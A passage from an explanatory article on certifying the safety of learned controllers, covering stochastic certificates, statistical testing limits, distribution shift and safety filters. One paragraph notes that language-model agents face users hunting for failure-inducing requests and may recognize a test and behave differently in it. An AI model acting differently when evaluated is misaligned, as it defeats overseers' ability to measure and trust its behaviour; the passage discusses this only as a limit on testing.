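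Two competing methods also achieved certificates over long horizons on the drone tasks, but their drones had learned to stay almost where they started, which avoided the obstacles but earned almost no reward. A safety certificate does not rule out this failure unless the definition of success includes progress towards the goal.

### Certificates for stochastic systems

*Training with Hard Constraints* deals with systems that random disturbances push around continuously. Simulating one starting state once is not enough to show that it is safe, because the next run from the same state may end differently. The paper instead trains a network Z(x) that limits the probability of failure from every starting state. It must satisfy four conditions:

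- Z is never negative.
- Z is at most 1 at every starting state.
- Z is at least b at every unsafe state.
- Z falls on average as the system moves, until it reaches the goal or an unsafe state.

The system then has a probability of at least 1 − 1/b of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. This holds because the average of Z starts at 1 or less and cannot rise. If more than one run in b reached a state where Z is at least b, the average would exceed 1. For b = 20, at least 95% of runs succeed.

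For each cell of the state space, the deterministic method bounds both Z and its average rate of change. The training loss adds up the worst possible violations over all cells, so a loss of zero guarantees that the conditions hold everywhere. The program splits cells where the bounds are too loose and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

The scenario-based method's linear program adjusts only the last layer of a trained network, making b as large as possible while keeping the conditions true at every sampled state. Computers can solve it quickly even with a million samples.

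The next table compares the two on geometric Brownian motion, a process whose random disturbances depend on the state. The conditions fail on at most a share ε of the state space, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| State variables | Cells | Time, deterministic | Time, one million samples | ε for the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 92 seconds | 0.013% |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds | 0.013% |
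| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 10 | Not run | Not run | 94 seconds | 0.013% |

The deterministic method took 27 times as long with five state variables as with four, though the times come from different computers. If a sixth variable had the same effect, training would take about five weeks. An earlier method that also divides the state space ran out of memory with three variables.

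The scenario-based method has the same ε for ten state variables as for two because, by the paper's formula, both cases have about 44 adjustable weights. The cases with four and five state variables have about 7. Adjusting these weights is necessary because every trained network violated a condition at one or more samples without it.

The process keeps the same simple structure however many state variables it has. The ten-dimensional result therefore shows that the linear program scales, but not that networks can learn certificates for complicated machines with ten state variables.

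The scenario-based certificate is also weaker than its small ε suggests. For ten state variables, the reported probability of success is 99.9994%, but this follows only if the conditions also hold in the small part of the state space that the samples may have missed. Each sample is a single state, but a run passes through many states and may enter that part, where Z could rise. A rollout test avoids this gap because it counts complete runs.

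Only the deterministic method can train a controller and its certificate together, because the conditions are no longer linear when the controller's weights can change. It did so for a model of the XV-15, a NASA tiltrotor aircraft, with three state variables and random disturbances. The task was to move from near-hover to forward flight. Training took almost 23 hours. The certified success probability was at least 95%, and every simulated flight succeeded.

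## What a probabilistic certificate leaves open

A random test bounds the share of starting states from which a controller fails, but doesn't show where those states lie. In a nine-dimensional box, a central cube with sides half as long as the box's takes up 2⁻⁹ of the volume, or about 0.195%. If the engineer draws starting states uniformly from the box, a certificate with ε = 0.2% is compatible with the controller failing from every state in that cube. Engineers often centre such a box on the machine's normal operating point, so the controller could fail where the machine spends most of its time.

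In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) note that a system can fail systematically under unlikely conditions and still count as "statistically safe". They consider probabilistic guarantees appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where occasional failures may be acceptable. In driving, many dangerous events are rare because they are extreme, and a probabilistic assessment can overlook them.

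### Failures concentrated in one place

The certificate allows for failure regions large enough that testing would probably reveal them. Certifying a failure probability of at most 0.2% with β = 10⁻⁶ takes 6,901 rollouts without a failure. About 13 of them would start in the central cube, so the engineer would almost certainly notice if the controller always failed there. But a cube with 36% of the box's side length takes up only 0.01% of the volume, and there is an even chance that none of the 6,901 rollouts starts in it. In two dimensions, a square with the same share of the area would have only 1% of the side length.

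A very large test that tolerates some failures could pass a controller that always fails in the central cube, so engineers should check where the failures occur as well as how many there are. They can also sample from states where the machine usually operates, but such a test includes few unusual states.

Another option is to certify every region separately. Cutting each of the nine axes in half gives 512 regions. With ε = 0.1% in each region and β = 10⁻⁶ overall, each region needs 20,044 rollouts without a failure, or about 10 million in total. Cutting each axis into ten parts gives a billion regions, which brings back the exponential growth that random testing had avoided. Each certificate also still bounds only the average failure rate over its region.

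Some of the researchers who tested image-based controllers with split conformal prediction have since tried a less demanding approach. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) studies machines that use a neural network to estimate their state from camera or laser-scanner data. The network's error depends on the state, for example because images blur at high speed. Their program divides the state space into boxes and gives each box i an error rate αᵢ, with the rates summing to α. A recorded run's score in a box is its largest estimation error there, and conformal prediction turns these scores into an error bound for the box. By the union bound, all the bounds hold along a whole run with probability at least 1 − α. A verifier then computes the states the machine can reach, using the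 bound for whichever box it is in.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boxes and their error rates. It favours tight bounds in boxes the machine visits often, and early in a run, because early errors grow as the verifier steps forward. Geng and colleagues report much smaller reachable sets than with bounds that depend only on time, both on the simulated mountain car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car.

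These bounds need more data as the number of boxes grows. With a single box and α = 5%, 19 runs are enough for a finite bound. With ten boxes at 0.5% each, every box needs 199 runs that pass through it. If no recorded run enters a box, the program merges it with a neighbour, so states without data get a bound from data recorded elsewhere.

The theorem also covers whole runs rather than individual states. If only 0.4% of runs enter a box, the estimation error could exceed the bound on every visit, and the total would still be within an allowed error rate of 0.5%. The calculation appears more conservative than the theorem because it uses only scores from runs that enter the box.

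### Testing around the current state

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, run local tests while the machine operates. In their simulation, which has 12 state variables, one drone must overtake another and fly through a gate first. The program first simulates 158 pairs of runs from neighbouring states to estimate how far the trajectories in each pair drift apart. It uses this estimate to mark a cautious set of states from which the learned policy should succeed.

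When the drone is outside this set, the program finds the nearest point on the set's boundary, draws 158 states from a ball around that point, and simulates the policy from each one. If a run fails, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the failure and repeats the test with new samples. If every run succeeds and the drone is inside the ball, the learned policy stays in control. Otherwise, a model-based planner takes over and steers towards a certified region. Over 500 starting states, this combination succeeded more often than the learned policy or the planner alone.

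The computing deadline restricts the test to ε = 10% and β = 0.1%. If the ball extends in all 12 dimensions, there is an even chance that none of the 158 samples land in a smaller ball at its centre with 64% of its radius. The program ran local checks in about 670 of 1,423 recorded steps (47%). At β = 0.1% per check, it could issue up to 0.67 wrong certificates on average, not counting repeated attempts within a step. Smith and colleagues leave a certificate for the whole procedure of shrinking and retesting to future work. The average step took 126 milliseconds to compute, but the drone needs a new input every 100 milliseconds.

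### The cost of excluding rare failures

In a fleet of 100,000 robots that each start once a day, a controller with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per run fails ten times a day on average. The number of rollouts needed grows as 1/ε, so certifying ε = 10⁻⁹ with β = 10⁻⁶ takes 13.8 billion rollouts without a failure.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined what such requirements mean for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

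Engineers can't shorten the testing much by fixing each failure they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such trends to six programs and estimated that finding the last bug before reaching the required reliability would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The same objection applies to retraining a network after each failure and extrapolating from its falling failure rate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic and argues that a numerical estimate is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all.

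Road deaths are more frequent than the failures that aviation permits, but they are still too rare for a quick test. In the United States in 2013, about 32,000 people died in 3 trillion miles of driving (Fortune, 2016), or 1.07 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has no higher death rate would take about 280 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 13 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

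In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Fleets have since driven far more. But a statistical test applies to one fixed controller, so after each software update, engineers need a separate argument for counting the earlier miles.

Simulation makes large tests much faster. If a GPU simulates 100 million steps of the cart and pole per second, 13.8 billion rollouts of 400 steps take about 15 hours. If the test also has to solve an MPC problem at every step, at 10 milliseconds each, it would take about 1,750 years on one processor core. Even with the faster test, the certified failure limit of 10⁻⁹ applies only to the simulated machine. If a cable comes loose in one run out of a million and the simulator doesn't model this, the real failure rate can be a thousand times the certified limit.

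### Looking for failures on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the number of rollouts by making dangerous conditions more common in the test. The engineer draws disturbances w from a distribution p_test instead of the real one, p_real, and corrects for the difference:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) Σ p_real(wᵢ)/p_test(wᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

Suppose that gust strength follows the standard normal distribution and that the controller fails when a gust exceeds 4.75, which happens in about one run in a million. Estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary runs. If the engineer instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, about half of the runs fail, and each failure gets a weight of at most 1/79,000. The same accuracy then takes only about 540 runs.

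The engineer has to know where the failures are. If the controller also fails when the gust is below −4.75, the true failure probability is twice as high. But the new distribution produces such gusts with a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so the test will miss them. Repeating the test would give nearly the same wrong answer. The calculation also needs the real probability of extreme gusts, for which engineers have the fewest measurements.

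Multilevel splitting requires less knowledge of the causes of failure. The program defines a series of increasingly dangerous levels, such as shrinking distances between the cart and the end of its rail. It makes several copies of each run that reaches the next level and continues the simulation only from those copies. If a tenth of the runs reach each new level, six levels correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 runs per level, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate in the ideal case. The actual error is larger because copies of the same run resemble each other. The method also needs a measure of how close a run is to failure, which is unavailable for faults that occur without warning.

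An adaptive search uses an optimizer to choose disturbances that bring the machine closer to failure, based on the results of earlier simulated runs. It can find failures that random testing almost never would, and engineers can use them to improve the controller. However, a search that finds no failures doesn't provide an upper limit on the failure probability. The binomial formula doesn't apply because the runs aren't independent.

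### When operation differs from the test

The same ratio of probabilities bounds the failure probability when the test uses the wrong distribution of starting states. If p_real(x)/p_test(x) never exceeds R, the failure probability in operation is at most Rε. Suppose the engineer samples uniformly from the nine-dimensional box, but the machine always starts in the central cube. Then R is 512, and a certificate with ε = 0.1% guarantees only that the controller fails in at most 51.2% of real runs.

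If operation includes conditions that never occur in the test, R is infinite, and the engineer has to assume that every run in those conditions fails. If 1% of real runs take place in such conditions and the others match the test, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known shift by giving each held-out score the weight p_real/p_test. Engineers can estimate this ratio by comparing starting states from testing and operation, without waiting for failures. But a large shift leaves little usable data. If the system starts only in the central cube during operation, about 27 of 13,809 uniformly sampled rollouts start there, and the rest get a weight of zero. With 27 scores, the lowest error rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is 3.6%.

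Distributionally robust methods require only an upper limit on the size of the shift. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. If this distance is at most 5%, an engineer who wants a threshold that holds in 90% of real runs can choose one that holds in 95% under the test distribution. This works well for moderate probabilities, but if the target is a failure rate of 0.1%, allowing for a shift of 0.1% requires a failure rate of zero under the test distribution. Test data alone cannot show how large a future shift will be.

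Conditions can also change during operation, so *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) gives recent measurements more weight. The i-th of n scores has relative weight ρⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ, where ρ is below 1. Conformal prediction also adds one infinite score with weight 1 to represent the unknown next measurement. If ρ is 0.99, this infinite score always has at least 1% of the total weight, so the method cannot give a finite bound at more than 99% confidence, however much data it collects.

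Pan and colleagues state that the resulting bound holds with the chosen probability, but in general, weighting data by age only reduces the effect of a shift. Barber and co-authors proved in 2023 that coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on the weights and how much the older data differ from the new. Engineers would have to limit that difference to get a definite probability. In simulations with a target of 60%, the bounds held between 57% and 67% of the time when the program learned online, with lower coverage during roughly the first ten seconds.

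An inaccurate simulator also introduces a shift that is difficult to measure. Tests on the real machine avoid this shift but usually include few runs. For example, 299 real runs without a failure certify a failure probability of at most 1% with 95% confidence, even if the simulated test certified 0.1%.

### Adversaries and language-model agents

A test can be misleading even if it models each individual disturbance accurately. Suppose the wind pushes the cart left or right with equal probability at every step, independently of earlier steps. The chance that it pushes in the same direction for the first three seconds, or 60 steps, is less than one in 10¹⁷. Random tests would practically never include this sequence, although an ordinary steady wind produces it.

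An opponent's disturbances may not follow a fixed distribution, because the opponent can observe the controller and choose the most harmful disturbance. A robust guarantee, in the terminology of Hsu and colleagues, covers every disturbance within an assumed limit. Engineers can also train an adversary to choose the disturbances, then test the controller against it from randomly sampled starting states. The resulting certificate applies to that adversary, but a better one may cause more failures. Computing the true worst case again requires reachability analysis, which is difficult in high dimensions.

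Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and using software tools, violate several of the assumptions. Users choose the inputs, and some deliberately search for requests that make an agent fail. They can then repeat and share those requests, so the failure rate in a sample of earlier requests no longer limits the rate in use. An agent may also recognize a test and behave differently in it, in which case the test measures a different closed loop from the one in operation, and more rollouts do not correct the error. Judging whether a run has failed can require a person or another model, either of which can be wrong. A random test can still estimate a fixed agent's failure rate on requests like those in the sample, provided that the agent behaves as it would in ordinary use and the judgments are accurate.

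### Safety filters and backup controllers

A safety filter can prevent some failures that testing did not find. The simplest form needs a safe set of states and a backup controller that can keep the machine inside it. The learned controller acts freely while the machine is well inside the set, and the backup takes over before the machine can leave.

For the braking cart, the safe set contains all states where the margin V is at least zero, and the backup is full braking. Suppose the cart moves at 2 m/s with half a metre of rail left, so that V is 0.1 m. If the network commands coasting for the next 0.05 seconds, V falls to exactly zero and the filter accepts the command, but must brake fully from the next step on. If the network commands acceleration at 5 m/s², V would fall to −0.11 m, so the filter brakes at once. The filter uses no information about the network, so it would work even if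 the network's outputs were random.

Switching between two controllers can make a machine shake. When Wabersich and colleagues tested a switching filter on a simulated pendulum, it kept the pendulum safe, but the torque jumped back and forth near the edge of the safe set. The safe set also covered only a small part of the permitted angles and speeds.

A control barrier function avoids abrupt switching by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. It requires

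dV/dt ≥ −κV,

where κ is a positive number. For the cart, dV/dt is −v(1 + u/a), with u the acceleration, so the condition becomes u ≤ a(κV/v − 1). With κ = 20 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the cart may at most coast when V is 0.1 m. It must brake at half strength when V is 0.05 m and at full strength when V is zero.

Approximate MPC can use its own earlier plans as backups. In the safety-augmented networks of Hose and co-authors, the network proposes a sequence of inputs instead of only the next one. A program simulates the sequence and checks that it satisfies the constraints and ends in a region where a simple controller with proven stability can take over. If the check fails, the machine follows the rest of the last accepted plan and then switches to the simple controller. The check takes only one simulation per step. If the first plan is safe and the model is accurate, a poor network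 can reduce performance but not safety. A random test then mainly measures how well the machine performs and how often it needs the backup.

If the model is learned, the filter needs to account for the model's errors. One approach is to train an ensemble of networks and keep every predicted trajectory within the constraints, with a larger safety margin where the predictions disagree. This makes the filter more cautious in unfamiliar states. But the spread of an ordinary ensemble is not a proven error bound, so this approach does not prove that the filter is safe.

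Pan and colleagues combine a control barrier function with the weighted conformal bound. A network learns how the real motion differs from the model, and the filter allows for the worst error within the bound. On a 38-gram quadrotor, they retrained the network in flight about twice a second, updated the bound ten times a second and computed inputs 100 times a second. With the bound set to 90% confidence, the quadrotor flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind from box fans.

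This confidence applies to the model error at each moment, not to a whole flight without a collision. Pan and colleagues also approximate the true error from noisy differences between successive measurements. They derive a second bound without this approximation, but it requires Lipschitz constants for the disturbance and the trajectory and is much more conservative. In a simulation with a changing disturbance, the robot kept an average distance of 0.36 m from the obstacle with the approximate bound and 2.62 m with the second. A robust filter without learning kept 1.59 m.

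Excessive caution can make a machine useless. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. With a larger safe set, a safety filter intervenes less often, but the set is harder to compute. The safe set also depends on assumed limits on disturbances, and many filters assume that the state is known exactly.

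### What a filter changes about testing

Industrial safety standards recommend a monitor and a backup around learned components. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, relate this advice to a formula for risk. The rate of severe harm equals the rate of hazardous behaviour multiplied by the probabilities that the behaviour causes a critical event, that the system loses control of that event, and that severe harm follows.

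Suppose a network behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours, and one in ten of these cases becomes critical. If the filter fails in one critical event out of 1,000, and a tenth of those failures cause severe harm, then severe harm occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours of operation without severe harm. Each of the four factors is at least one in a thousand, so engineers can estimate each from a much smaller test.

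But they have to test the filter in the critical situations that the network creates. A filter that works in 99.9% of randomly drawn states might still fail in most of those situations. The network and the filter can also fail for the same reason. If both use the same position sensor, for example, a wrong reading can make the network drive the cart towards the end of its rail and make the filter calculate that there is plenty of room to brake. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running several separately written programs side by side. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities is correct only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli found that experiments cannot establish this at the reliability levels required in aviation.
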